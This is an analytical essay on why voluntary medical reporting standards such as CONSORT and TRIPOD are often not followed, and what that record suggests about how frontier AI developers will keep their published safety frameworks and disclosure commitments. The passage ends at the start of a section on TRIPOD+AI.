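# Why voluntary reporting standards go unfollowed, and what that predicts for AI safety commitments

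## Reporting standards in medicine and safety promises in AI

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a published medical study should state. Researchers have been writing such checklists since the mid-1990s. The best known is CONSORT, which covers randomised trials, studies in which chance decides who receives which treatment. An author who ignores a checklist usually breaks no law. Although journals may ask authors to follow one and colleagues may expect it, many authors leave out much of what it covers.

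Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made comparable promises since 2023. They have said they will publish policies on dangerous capabilities, report how they tested new models, and hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Most of these are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep.

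Researchers have long scored published medical trials against checklists, thousands of them in total. AI has no comparable record, and no AI company published a safety policy of the modern kind until September 2023. How much we can infer about AI companies from the medical scores depends on what those scores measure.

### One item on a checklist

The EQUATOR Network keeps the main online library of reporting guidelines. Its *What is a reporting guideline?* defines a guideline as a list of the minimum items a paper should include, with an explanation of how its developers arrived at the list. The items should give readers enough information to understand the study, other researchers enough to repeat it, and doctors enough to use it in treating patients.

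The 2025 version of CONSORT has 30 items. Item 18, which covers how a trial conceals upcoming treatment assignments, shows why they matter. Randomisation is meant to keep doctors' preferences out of the comparison. If doctors chose who received a new heart drug, healthier patients might end up in one group, and survival could differ between the groups even if the drug had no effect. Randomisation prevents this only if the people recruiting patients cannot find out the next assignment.

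Suppose a trial keeps its treatment assignments in numbered envelopes thin enough to see through. A doctor holds the next envelope up to a lamp, sees that it assigns the placebo, and decides that the very sick patient who would receive it isn't right for the trial. The order of assignments is still random, but the two groups are no longer comparable. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion text to the checklist for trial protocols, gives envelopes that people can see through, or unseal and reseal, as an example of this problem.

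Trialists use the term "allocation concealment" for protection against this. Item 18 requires authors to describe the mechanism, such as a central computer or telephone line, or sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed containers. Item 19 requires them to state whether the people who enrolled patients had access to the list.

A reader who learns only that a trial was "randomised" knows very little about how patients were assigned to treatments. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that authors have used the word for assignment by alternation, hospital number and date of birth, all of which a recruiting doctor can predict. It also cites studies in which trials with inadequate or unclear concealment of upcoming assignments gave larger estimates of treatment effects than trials that reported adequate concealment. So a reader who finds no description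 of the method has reason to distrust the result but cannot tell how much to distrust it.

### Who writes the checklists, and who could enforce them

Almost any group of researchers can write a reporting guideline. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research* (Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, 2024) found links to 606 of them in the EQUATOR library in January 2024. The larger ones go through an elaborate process. For the latest CONSORT, 317 people answered the first round of a survey on which items to include (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 statement*). They included 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives, with some overlap. Thirty experts then debated the results at a two-day meeting, and a small executive group settled the wording. The people who set the standard are therefore largely those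 who will have to meet it or apply it.

A journal endorses a guideline when it states that authors should or must follow it, even if no one checks whether they do. Many journals and the main associations of medical editors endorse CONSORT. Wang and colleagues read the author instructions of 559 biomedical journals from 11 large publishers and found that 410 mentioned at least one of five prominent guidelines.

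Some journals endorse a reporting standard without mentioning it in their instructions to authors. The website of PRISMA, the checklist for systematic reviews, listed 47 of the journals as endorsers, but only ten of those mentioned PRISMA in their instructions. For CONSORT, 73 of the 90 listed endorsers mentioned it.

Enforcing a standard, unlike endorsing it, means checking whether reports meet it and imposing a consequence when they do not. In medicine, journals are the obvious enforcers because their editors can refuse to publish. The EQUATOR Network recommends that both editorial staff and peer reviewers help check reports, but the difficulty is staff time. McGrath, Moher and McInnes (2019), in *Steps toward more complete reporting of systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, call the burden of checking every submission by hand enormous, and conclude that enforcement rests mostly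 on peer reviewers and editors as part of their ordinary work.

Only a few journals publish their peer reviews, and Wang and colleagues searched these reviews for the names of reporting guidelines. At *BMC Medicine*, 4 of 331 reviewers' reports mentioned CONSORT; at *PLOS Medicine*, 20 of 326 did. The count is crude, since many papers in a general medical journal are not trials and a reviewer may work through a checklist without naming it. But at the journal *Trials*, 328 of 728 reports mentioned SPIRIT, the checklist for trial protocols, so reviewers can evidently refer to guidelines in large numbers where a journal's habits encourage it.

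### What AI companies promise

The central document in AI is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for a stated response. For example, one threshold in the version of Anthropic's framework in force in late 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it would need stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse.

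*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine defined capability thresholds, nine gave conditions under which the company would halt a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Readers therefore can't infer much about what a company has committed to do from the fact that it has a safety framework. Each company also writes its own framework and publishes it on its own website, where no editor can send it back for revision.

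Frontier developers also publish system cards, which some companies call model cards. These reports accompany new AI models and describe each model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added.

### Publication, disclosure and conduct

Trial teams and AI companies both make promises of three kinds, and it is possible to keep one while breaking another.

It usually takes an outsider only a few minutes to check whether someone has kept a promise to publish a document. A trial team may promise to publish its protocol, the plan it wrote before enrolling anyone. An AI company may promise to publish a safety framework, as sixteen companies did at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the text of their commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

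A promise of disclosure concerns what a document contains. Researchers who follow CONSORT promise to state how they concealed treatment assignments. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised, among other things, to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and the system card is the usual place for that. Checking this kind of promise takes longer because someone has to go through the document with a list and decide, item by item, whether the information is present.

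Conduct is the hardest to see from outside. A trial team whose protocol provides for a central telephone line must actually ring it before assigning each participant. A company whose framework rules out deploying a model above some threshold without certain safeguards must hold the model back, perhaps while a competitor is releasing one. The Seoul companies said that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. The published document is poor evidence of whether anyone kept such a promise, and logs, internal emails and the memories of staff are better.

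California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so a company could publish its framework and still violate the law by not complying with it.

Reporting checklists measure only disclosure. CONSORT's item 19, for example, asks for a statement of whether the people enrolling patients had access to the list of assignments, and a report that says they all did meets the item. Hopewell and colleagues state that CONSORT contains no recommendations on how to conduct a trial and should not be used as a test of quality. A badly run trial with an honest report can score 100%, and so, in principle, can a system card in which a company admits that it released a model in breach of its own framework.

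The medical evidence on checklists therefore bears directly on whether AI companies will disclose what they said they would, but only indirectly on whether they will behave as they said they would. Trials that don't clearly report how they concealed treatment assignments tend to have inflated results, which suggests that silence in a report is, on average, a bad sign about the study. Having to report a method also gives a team some reason to improve it, for example by using opaque envelopes to conceal assignments. Checklist scores have little bearing on promises to publish, whose closer medical counterpart is trial registration, the practice of entering a trial in a public registry before it starts.

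### Scoring adherence

Adherence is the share of a standard's items that a report in fact meets. To get it, an assessor divides the number of items met by the number of items that apply. Heus, Damen and colleagues (2018), in *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies*, did this for 146 papers using TRIPOD, the checklist for studies of models that predict a patient's illness or prognosis. The median paper scored 44%. (All of the papers predate TRIPOD, so the figure is a baseline.)

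By the count Heus and colleagues used, 31 TRIPOD items can apply to a hypothetical paper that presents one new prediction model. One item covers how the study sorted patients into risk groups. This study created none, so the item doesn't count in the numerator or the denominator, which leaves 30. The paper reports 12 of these completely and 6 in part, and omits the other 12. Only complete items count, so its score is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

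The partly covered items score zero because Heus and colleagues gave credit only when every element of an item was present. For example, one item requires the dates when recruitment began and ended and when follow-up ended, and a paper that gives only two of the three fails it. If another assessor gave half marks for partly covered items, the same paper would score 15 ÷ 30, or 50%.

Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, found that some studies scored items yes or no, some added a middle category for partial reporting, and some used a five-point scale, with no consensus on which to use. Scorers can also disagree about whether an item applies. TRIPOD's developers found that items with wording such as "if applicable" were among the hardest to score. A ten-point gap between two literature reviews may therefore reflect only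 a difference in scoring rules. Scores are much safer to compare when one team applies one rule to many papers, and the same caution applies to anyone who grades AI companies against a rubric.

Even a careful score of this type counts every item the same. In the TRIPOD study, 96% of the models came with an overall interpretation of the results, which is easy to write, but only 17% came with the full model, meaning all the numbers a doctor would need to calculate a patient's risk. A paper that offers an interpretation and withholds the model gets the same credit on these two items as a paper that does the reverse, though only the second is useful in treating patients. Logullo and colleagues note more generally that two manuscripts can have equal adherence and quite different gaps. Similarly, an AI company might get the same credit for a paragraph on a model's intended uses as for the results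 of the model's biological weapons tests.

The other weakness is that an unreported step may still have been taken. Hopewell and colleagues cite two studies in which 78% and 85% of trial reports gave too little information to judge allocation concealment. Those percentages are not rates of bad practice, because researchers who checked the protocols of some trials that did not report concealment found that the teams had concealed the assignments properly and left it out of the paper. Protocols do not always provide the answer either. In a Danish sample, more than half did not describe concealment adequately.

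Reports can also make a trial look better than it was. Trialists call a study double blind when, roughly, neither the patients nor the people treating and assessing them know who received what. Researchers surveyed the trialists behind 200 trials published as double blind and found that about one in five had not blinded the participants, the healthcare providers or the data collectors.

A system card that omits a test raises the same doubt. The company may not have run the test, or it may have run it and withheld the result. The Seoul text in AGORA permits withholding where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. A low disclosure score is therefore good evidence that outsiders lack information, but weaker evidence about what the company did.

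How often will frontier developers keep their promises about publication, disclosure and conduct, and how much can medicine's experience with voluntary standards help us predict this? Forecasting from a reference class means using the success rate of similar past cases as a first estimate, then adjusting it for how the new case differs.

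## CONSORT, the checklist for randomised trials

A first forecast needs past cases with a long record, and CONSORT has one. Researchers have scored trial reports against it for about twenty-five years, one field or journal at a time. A few larger surveys have tracked its most important items across tens of thousands of trials.

### Four versions in thirty years

In the early 1990s, trialists and journal editors began to organise against trial reports that left out how the trial was done. Two 1994 initiatives, Standardised Reporting of Trials and Asilomar, led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. That year the statistician Douglas Altman stated its principle, which Hopewell and colleagues quote at the start of the 2025 version: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done."

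The CONSORT group revised the checklist to 22 items in 2001, 25 in 2010 and the current 30 in 2025. It grew partly because outsiders can now look up more about a trial. *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) notes that in 1996 the journal article was the only public record of many trials. The 2001 revision called trial registration desirable, and the 2010 revision made it an item. The 2025 revision has a section on open science, for reporting where readers can find the registry entry, protocol, statistical analysis plan and data.

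The 2025 checklist also covers several things that earlier versions did not, including authors' conflicts of interest, how the team looked for harms, how it handled missing data, and whether patients received the treatment as planned. Under the rewritten item 10, authors should declare any outcomes or analyses they had not specified in advance. This is relevant to outcome switching, which means reporting different outcomes from those stated in advance without disclosing the change.

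All this has made CONSORT harder to follow. The 1996 checklist fitted on half a page, and the detailed version of the 2025 checklist runs to 12 pages. There are also 32 extensions for particular kinds of trial, and authors are usually told to consult four or five documents. Mayo-Wilson, who helped write several of the extensions, adds that for some items nobody has defined what counts as complete reporting. It is easy to check whether a paper gives the ratio in which the trial assigned patients to the two groups, but much harder to judge whether it says enough about the scientific background.

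### What endorsing journals ask for

Journals took up CONSORT slowly. Surveys in 2003, 2007 and 2014 covered the author instructions of roughly the same leading journals, the top five in each of 33 specialties and the top 15 in general medicine by impact factor (the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive). The share that mentioned CONSORT rose from 22% to 38% and then to 63% (Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016, *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*). None of the 89 journals in all three surveys dropped its endorsement.

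Endorsement is less consistent outside that elite. Wang and colleagues found CONSORT in the instructions of 287 of 559 journals (51%). Their sample was broader and probably included some journals that publish few trials or none, so the lower figure doesn't mean that endorsement has fallen since 2014. All 24 Lancet journals and all 13 JAMA journals mentioned CONSORT, but only 6 of 96 Taylor & Francis journals did.

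In 2014, 18 years after CONSORT first appeared, 106 of 168 leading journals endorsed it, but only 44 of those required authors to use it. Another 56 recommended it, and the other six were too vague to classify. Only 38 journals, fewer than a quarter of the 168, required a completed checklist with the manuscript, the one document that would have let an editor check an author's work quickly. Some instructions were also out of date, with eleven journals citing the 2001 version and two citing the 1996 version.

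Journal offices were sometimes wrong about what they asked of authors. *Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by high impact factor medical journals* (Hopewell, Altman and colleagues, 2008) reports a 2007 questionnaire sent to the editorial offices of 165 journals. Forty-seven offices said their author instructions mentioned CONSORT, but 11 of them were wrong. Only 22 of the 53 that answered the question said they used CONSORT in peer review. The true share was probably lower, since fewer than four in ten offices replied and endorsing journals were more likely to reply.

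### The Cochrane review

The main evidence on whether endorsement makes a difference comes from a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the review. The reviewers searched for every study up to early 2010 that had scored trial reports against the 1996 or 2001 checklist and allowed a comparison between journals or over time. They found 50, covering 16,604 trials.

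The reviewers then compared trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT with trials in journals that did not, using 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four more detailed questions about blinding, and a total score. They calculated a relative risk for each outcome, which is the share of trials in endorsing journals that reported the item adequately divided by the share in the other journals. A value of 1 means no difference. Because the underlying studies were of doubtful quality, the reviewers used a strict 99% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and counted a difference as statistically significant only if that range excluded 1.

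Of the 27 outcomes, 25 favoured the endorsing journals, five of them significantly. The table lists the four individual items that reached significance, then the two on which endorsing journals did no better.

| Item | Relative risk | 99% interval | Evaluations | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 | 16 | 2,396 |
| Sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 | 11 | 1,843 |
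| Sequence generation | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 | 14 | 2,231 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 | 5 | 513 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 6 | 638 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 | 6 | 683 |

The figure for allocation concealment means that a trial in an endorsing journal was 1.81 times as likely as one elsewhere to explain adequately how it kept upcoming assignments hidden. According to the abstract of the full review, Cochrane's *CONsolidated Standards Of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, 45% of trials in endorsing journals did so, compared with 22% of trials elsewhere. (Dividing these percentages gives about 2, which differs from 1.81 because the review averaged the ratios from 16 separate evaluations.) More than half the trials in journals that had publicly backed CONSORT therefore still failed one of its most important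 items.

Sequence generation is the method a team used to produce its random order, such as a computer program or a table of random numbers. A relative risk of 1.59 means that if 40 of every 100 trials in non-endorsing journals described this method, about 64 of every 100 in endorsing journals would. The sample size item covers how the team decided how many patients to enrol. A team normally calculates this number beforehand from the smallest benefit it would care about and the chance of error it will accept. Without the calculation, readers cannot tell whether the trial was too small to find anything, or whether the team stopped when the results looked good. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.61 times as likely to report this item.

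The fifth significant result was the total score, which was 0.68 standard deviations higher for trials in endorsing journals. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trial in an endorsing journal would score higher than about three quarters of the trials published elsewhere.

Of the two items at the bottom of the table, details of the treatments has a narrow interval, so endorsement probably made almost no difference to it. Authors may well describe the drug and the dose without a checklist, and an item that nearly everybody reports has little room to improve. For who could take part, the interval runs from a large deterioration to a large improvement, so the effect is unknown. The small gain for scientific background is fragile. It shrank to 1.05 and was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers dropped evaluations that did not strictly fit their definition of endorsement.

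### Did endorsement cause the difference?

Chance is very unlikely to explain these results. With 27 comparisons at the 1% level, chance alone would produce about 0.27 significant results on average, and the review found five. Confounding is a much bigger concern, because no evaluation randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT or not, and only 4 of the 53 reports in the review mentioned adjusting for other differences.

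Those other differences are probably large. Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time*, found that 38% of trials in journals with an impact factor of 10 or more gave too little information to judge allocation concealment, compared with 73% in journals without an impact factor. They suggest that prestigious journals may have more staff, use methodologists as reviewers and choose their trials more strictly. Such a journal would publish better reports with or without CONSORT, and may also be more likely to endorse it.

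Endorsement surveys found that in 2014, 86% of the journals that mentioned CONSORT also mentioned trial registration, compared with 24% of the rest. Endorsement goes together with a general concern for method, so differences between endorsers and non-endorsers can't be attributed to CONSORT alone.

Comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT would remove fixed differences of this sort. The Cochrane reviewers tried this, but only 11 evaluations qualified, and for 15 of the 27 outcomes fewer than five evaluations had any data. Such a comparison also credits CONSORT with any improvement happening everywhere at the time. Three of the five people who wrote the published summary declared that they formed the executive of the CONSORT Group. The summary still concluded only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting, and the 2025 statement says that a causal effect cannot be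 proven.

The error could also run the other way and make the effect look too small. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser if it had published a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT in its instructions or demanded a completed checklist. The reviewers could not separate these, since journals seldom disclose what their editors do with a submission. They concluded that endorsement had so far been a weak intervention because journals were not sending authors a clear message. If most endorsing journals only expressed support, the comparison would tell us little about the effect of requiring the checklist. Authors can also follow CONSORT when writing for a journal that never mentions it, which would further narrow the gap between endorsing and non-endorsing journals.

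More recent studies suggest that journals' CONSORT requirements often have little effect. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* covers 31 trials in a rare disease of the blood vessels. Fifteen of the 20 journals that published them asked authors to follow CONSORT, and eight asked for the checklist to be uploaded or available on request. Three of the 31 reports mentioned following the checklist, and one included it. Authors may have sent other checklists to editors privately, so the count is a minimum. *The reporting of CONSORT items and key feasibility elements* examines pilot trials in hip and knee replacement. After adjustment, reports in journals that mandated CONSORT scored 1.4 percentage points lower than others, with a 95% interval from 7.9 points lower to 5.0 higher. This result is compatible with a small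 benefit from mandates but hardly with a large one.

In observational studies, journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete trial reports than those that don't, though some of the difference is probably due to the kind of journal that endorses. Even the endorsing journals' reports are far from complete. A later section covers randomised experiments that tested ways of checking authors' work.

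### Trial reports since the 1990s

The long-run trend can be measured without sorting journals by whether they endorse CONSORT. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?* (To, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined 284 trials of treatments for chronic disease, published in five top general medical journals and five top specialist ones in the first three months of 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010. The share that adequately described allocation concealment was 32% in both 1995 and 2000, 42% in 2005 and 58% in 2010.

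Over the same years, the share of reports with a flow diagram rose from 6.5% to 84%, and general and specialist journals ended up almost level. The diagram, introduced with CONSORT, shows how many patients joined a trial, how many dropped out and how many the team analysed. However, the share of reports rated good on a five-point scale for describing randomisation, blinding and dropouts rose from 22% to 77% in general journals, while it went from 37% to 33% in specialist journals.

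Ten leading journals are a flattering sample. Dechartres and colleagues examined 20,920 trials from 3,136 journals, using assessments made for Cochrane reviews. For each trial in a review, two trained assessors judge whether its methods carry a low, high or "unclear" risk of bias, where "unclear" means that the report gives too little information to decide. Between 1986–1990 and 2011–2014, the unclear share fell from 69% to 31% for sequence generation and from 70% to 45% for allocation concealment. That is a sobering base rate for voluntary disclosure, since 15 to 18 years after CONSORT appeared, almost half of trials still did not adequately report allocation concealment, which takes one sentence to describe.

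In the same data, among trials that clearly reported their concealment method, the share using an inadequate one fell from 33% to 12%. Some teams surely started running better trials, but the figure would also fall if teams that had always used good methods began to report them. Among all trials, including those that didn't clearly report a method, the share with a clearly inadequate one fell only from 9.8% to 6.4%, while the share with a clearly adequate one rose from about 20% to 49%. Most of the change is therefore a shift from not clearly reporting a method to reporting an adequate one, which better reporting alone would produce.

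Against the trend, the proportion of trials with inadequate blinding of patients and staff rose slightly, from 31% to 36%. Part of this rise may come from the mix of treatments being tested, since surgery and physiotherapy are hard to disguise.

These judgements are somewhat noisy. Where two Cochrane reviews had rated the same trial, they agreed 83% of the time on sequence generation and 75% on concealment. Still, other surveys give a similar picture. Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues, in *The effect of the CONSORT statement*, grouped 989 trials by CONSORT's publication dates. Across all items, "unclear" ratings were no rarer in 1996–2000 or 2001–2009 than before CONSORT, and fell only from 2010. For sequence generation, the improvement began in the 2001–2009 group. This slow improvement is consistent with the slow spread of endorsement, but equally consistent with better training in research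 methods.

The largest survey, *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues, 2021), used software to estimate each trial's risk of bias. Between the early 1990s and 2010–2018, the average risk from poor or unclear concealment fell from 63% to 51%, and the risk from sequence generation fell from 54% to 36%. The software matched human assessors only about 70% of the time on these two items, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Vinkers and colleagues also searched every article for CONSORT's name. It appeared in about 20% of the trials from 2010–2018, and in only 26% of those in journals with an impact factor above 10. Authors can follow a checklist without naming it, but most evidently saw no need to mention it.

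Newer studies mostly cover a single field and still score trials against the 2010 checklist, so they do not yet measure adherence to the 2025 revision. Their results vary widely. The vasculitis trials met a median of 83% of items. *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* rates 62 of 74 articles as adequate overall, though only 65% described sequence generation and 31% gave the protocol's location. In *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions*, which concerns people with mild cognitive impairment, only seven of 37 items were reported in at least 80% of the trials, and allocation concealment was reported in 33%.

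CONSORT has an extension for abstracts, which may be all that a busy doctor reads. *Adherence to CONSORT for Abstracts in Orthodontic Randomized Controlled Trials (2024)* scored 192 abstracts from four leading journals, all of which had endorsed CONSORT for years. The mean score was 66%, falling from 71% for 2018 to 59% for 2022. The decline may not be real, because the last year contributed only 18 trials and the comparison between years doesn't adjust for journal. But earlier studies of orthodontic abstracts had found 60% for 2006–2011 and 69% for 2012–2017, so there is no sign of steady progress.

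### Cheap and visible items

One might expect authors to start with the items that are easiest to report and whose absence an editor would notice at once. The flow diagram supports the second part of this, since an editor needs no expertise to see whether a paper includes one. In the journals that To and colleagues studied, it was also the first item to improve. Between 1995 and 2000, the share of trial reports with a flow diagram rose from 6.5% to 29%, and from 6% to 64% in the general medical journals, while reporting of allocation concealment did not improve.

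A flow diagram takes work, though, because the team must have kept count of everyone who entered and left the trial. Explaining concealment takes only a sentence about envelopes or a telephone line, provided that the team used them, yet its reporting has lagged throughout. In the nutrition trials, 95% reported the flow of participants and 33% explained concealment. Sequence generation is no more visible than concealment and takes about as many words to report, yet its reporting has improved much faster from the same starting point. Perhaps this is because a good answer is easier to give once the trial is over. Almost any team can name the program that produced its random numbers, but a team that left its allocation list on a desk has no good method of concealment to report.

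The orthodontic abstracts are even stronger evidence against effort as the explanation. Only 17% named a funder, which takes a few words. But 74% did in the *American Journal of Orthodontics and Dentofacial Orthopedics* and none did in *The Angle Orthodontist*, although both journals limit abstracts to 250 words. Trial registration numbers appeared in 74% of abstracts in the first journal and 1% in the second. Neither effort nor space can explain gaps that large between two journals in one specialty, so the more likely cause is a difference in what their editors accept.

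Many of the highest scores are little evidence of CONSORT's influence, because they are for items, such as the objective, that a paper makes no sense without. Every orthodontic abstract stated its objective, treatments and conclusions. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* found that 98.5% of 400 abstracts gave the objective but none fully described the randomisation. Adherence scores count every item equally, so the average can be respectable even when the checklist has changed little.

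In the Cochrane review, sixteen evaluations scored the flow of participants, as many as for any other item, but the gap between endorsing and non-endorsing journals was not significant for that item. The significant gaps were mostly in less conspicuous methods items. This does not contradict the trend in To and colleagues' sample, because flow diagrams could have spread to every kind of journal at once, but it leaves the evidence that visibility matters resting largely on one item in ten journals. Vinkers and colleagues found registration numbers in 0.4% of trials from the early 1990s and 47% of those from 2010–2018. That rise adds little support for visibility, because leading editors had announced in 2004 that they would not consider unregistered trials, and such enforcement is a much stronger push than a place on a checklist.

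## TRIPOD and the checklists for machine-learning studies

CONSORT has had almost thirty years to spread, and the basic design of a randomised trial has changed little in that time. Checklists for AI are newer, and the methods they cover change faster. Their closest parallel in medicine is TRIPOD, the 2015 checklist for clinical prediction models. Its developers replaced it in 2024 because so much of the field had moved to machine learning.

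### What readers need from a prediction model

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or that a given outcome will occur later (a prognostic model). Doctors use these models to decide whom to refer, test or treat. The Framingham risk score, for example, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX estimates the risk of fractures. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 731 studies of COVID-19 prediction models from the first year of the pandemic.

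Many of these models are equations. In a simple invented one, a patient's score starts at −6 and rises by 0.05 for each year of age and by 0.7 for smoking. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) then converts the score into a risk. A 60-year-old smoker scores −2.3, a risk of about 9%. If the paper gives the weights for age and smoking but leaves out the starting value (the intercept), a reader can still work out that smoking roughly doubles the odds of the illness, but not anyone's risk. With a starting value of −5, the same smoker's risk would be 21%.

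Readers also need to know how well the model performs. Discrimination is its ability to give higher risks to patients who fall ill than to those who do not. Calibration is how closely its predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. A model that doubled everyone's predicted risk could have excellent discrimination and still lead to unnecessary treatment for many people.

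TRIPOD covers all of this in 37 items: 25 apply to every study, six only to papers that develop a model, and six only to papers that validate one, meaning they test it on patients whose data were not used to develop it. Authors should state where their data came from, how they handled missing data and how they built the model. They should also present the full model, including the intercept, and report discrimination and calibration. Like CONSORT, TRIPOD is not a test of a study's quality, as its founding paper, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, explains.

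### The years after 2015

Heus and colleagues measured the 44% baseline in papers from the ten journals with the highest impact factor in each of 37 medical fields. Individual papers met between 16% and 81% of the items that applied to them. Papers in the more prestigious of these journals scored no higher than the rest.

Publishing TRIPOD barely raised the average reporting score in the first two years. Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, compared 32 papers from 2012–2014 with 38 from 2016–2017, all from seven top general medical journals. The average score rose from 74% to 76%, with a 95% interval for the change of −4 to +7 points. Reporting improved on 16 items and worsened on 17. The share of papers reporting calibration rose from 66% to 87%, but the share that properly described the patients fell from 50% to 37%.

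Even before TRIPOD, these papers scored far higher than those reviewed by Heus and colleagues. The seven journals are among the most demanding in medicine, and more than half the papers came from *The BMJ*, so they probably show how a new checklist fares where reporting is already fairly good. Reporting was worse in obstetrics, but the result was similar. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* covers ten years of papers in leading journals and finds no improvement after TRIPOD's release.

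Few authors seem to have used the checklist. Kaiser, Diehl and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting Quality of Studies Developing and Validating Melanoma Prediction Models*, had six reviewers score 42 studies published since 1988. Twelve appeared after TRIPOD, and researchers reported following it in only three. The median score was 75% for those three and 56% for the other studies. Careful authors may be more likely both to cite a checklist and to report fully, so TRIPOD itself probably accounts for only part of the 19-point gap. In the seven general journals, papers that cited TRIPOD scored no better than papers that did not.

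### Machine-learning papers and the items they leave out

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, examined papers from 2018 and 2019, three to four years after TRIPOD was published. They screened a random tenth of the 24,814 articles they found in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and identified 152 eligible studies. Two reviewers scored each study against TRIPOD. The median study met 38.7% of the items, and the best met 65%. Researchers stated that they had followed TRIPOD in five of the 152 studies.

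*Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2021) found much the same in 62 cancer studies from 2019, with a median of 41%. Both figures are a little below the 44% that Heus and colleagues found for regression, the older family of methods that produces equations like the one above. This is weak evidence that machine-learning authors report less, because Heus and colleagues looked only at leading journals, whereas Andaur Navarro and colleagues took studies from any journal in PubMed.

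The two groups of papers also leave out many of the same items. The table gives the share of regression models (Heus and colleagues) and of machine-learning studies (Andaur Navarro and colleagues) with complete reporting of each item.

| What the paper should give | Regression, before TRIPOD | Machine learning, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 95% | 98% |
| How the team handled missing data | 39% | 29% |
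| How the team built the model | 24% | 14% |
| Characteristics of the patients | 21% | 25% |
| The full model | 17% | 5% |
| The model's performance | 14% | 6% |
| An informative title | 5% | 5% |
| A complete abstract | 2% | 0% |

The low rates for titles and abstracts overstate the problem, because a title must contain four elements to count, including whether the study develops or validates a model, and an abstract must contain twelve. Still, an uninformative title makes a model hard to find, and Heus and colleagues point out that researchers may then build a new one instead of testing the existing one.

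The gaps further up the table do more harm, such as not reporting how a team handled missing data. Hospitals tend to order blood tests for patients who look ill. If a team drops every patient without a result, it trains its model on the sicker ones, and the model may exaggerate the risk for everyone else. Readers cannot tell whether this happened unless they know how the team handled the missing results.

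Reports of model performance usually fall short because they omit calibration. Heus and colleagues found that discrimination was reported for 79% of models and calibration for 29%. Among the machine-learning studies, 70% named a measure of discrimination in their methods and 12.5% named a measure of calibration. Readers therefore usually learn how well a model ranks patients but seldom learn whether its predicted risks are accurate, which a doctor needs to know when deciding on treatment.

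Other people need the full model to use it or check it on their own patients. Machine-learning models usually cannot be printed as an equation. A random forest, for instance, combines the answers of many decision trees, so its authors would have to share the software or offer an online calculator. Only ten of the 62 cancer studies gave enough information for someone else to apply the model to a new patient. Heus and colleagues acknowledge that a team may withhold its model because it thinks nobody should use it. But if a paper leaves the model out without explanation, readers cannot tell whether the reason was that, carelessness or commercial secrecy.

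Some reviews have found much higher scores. *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury* reports a median of 74% for 19 studies. Its scoring was probably milder, since it credits 14 of the 19 with complete titles and abstracts, although few of the abstracts named the predictors, which TRIPOD requires. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* reports a median of 65% for 30 studies of oesophageal cancer, scored on TRIPOD's successor, though only 23% provided the model's code. The strict reviews are better for comparing sets of papers, because they used nearly the same form and the same all-or-nothing rule.

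### TRIPOD+AI

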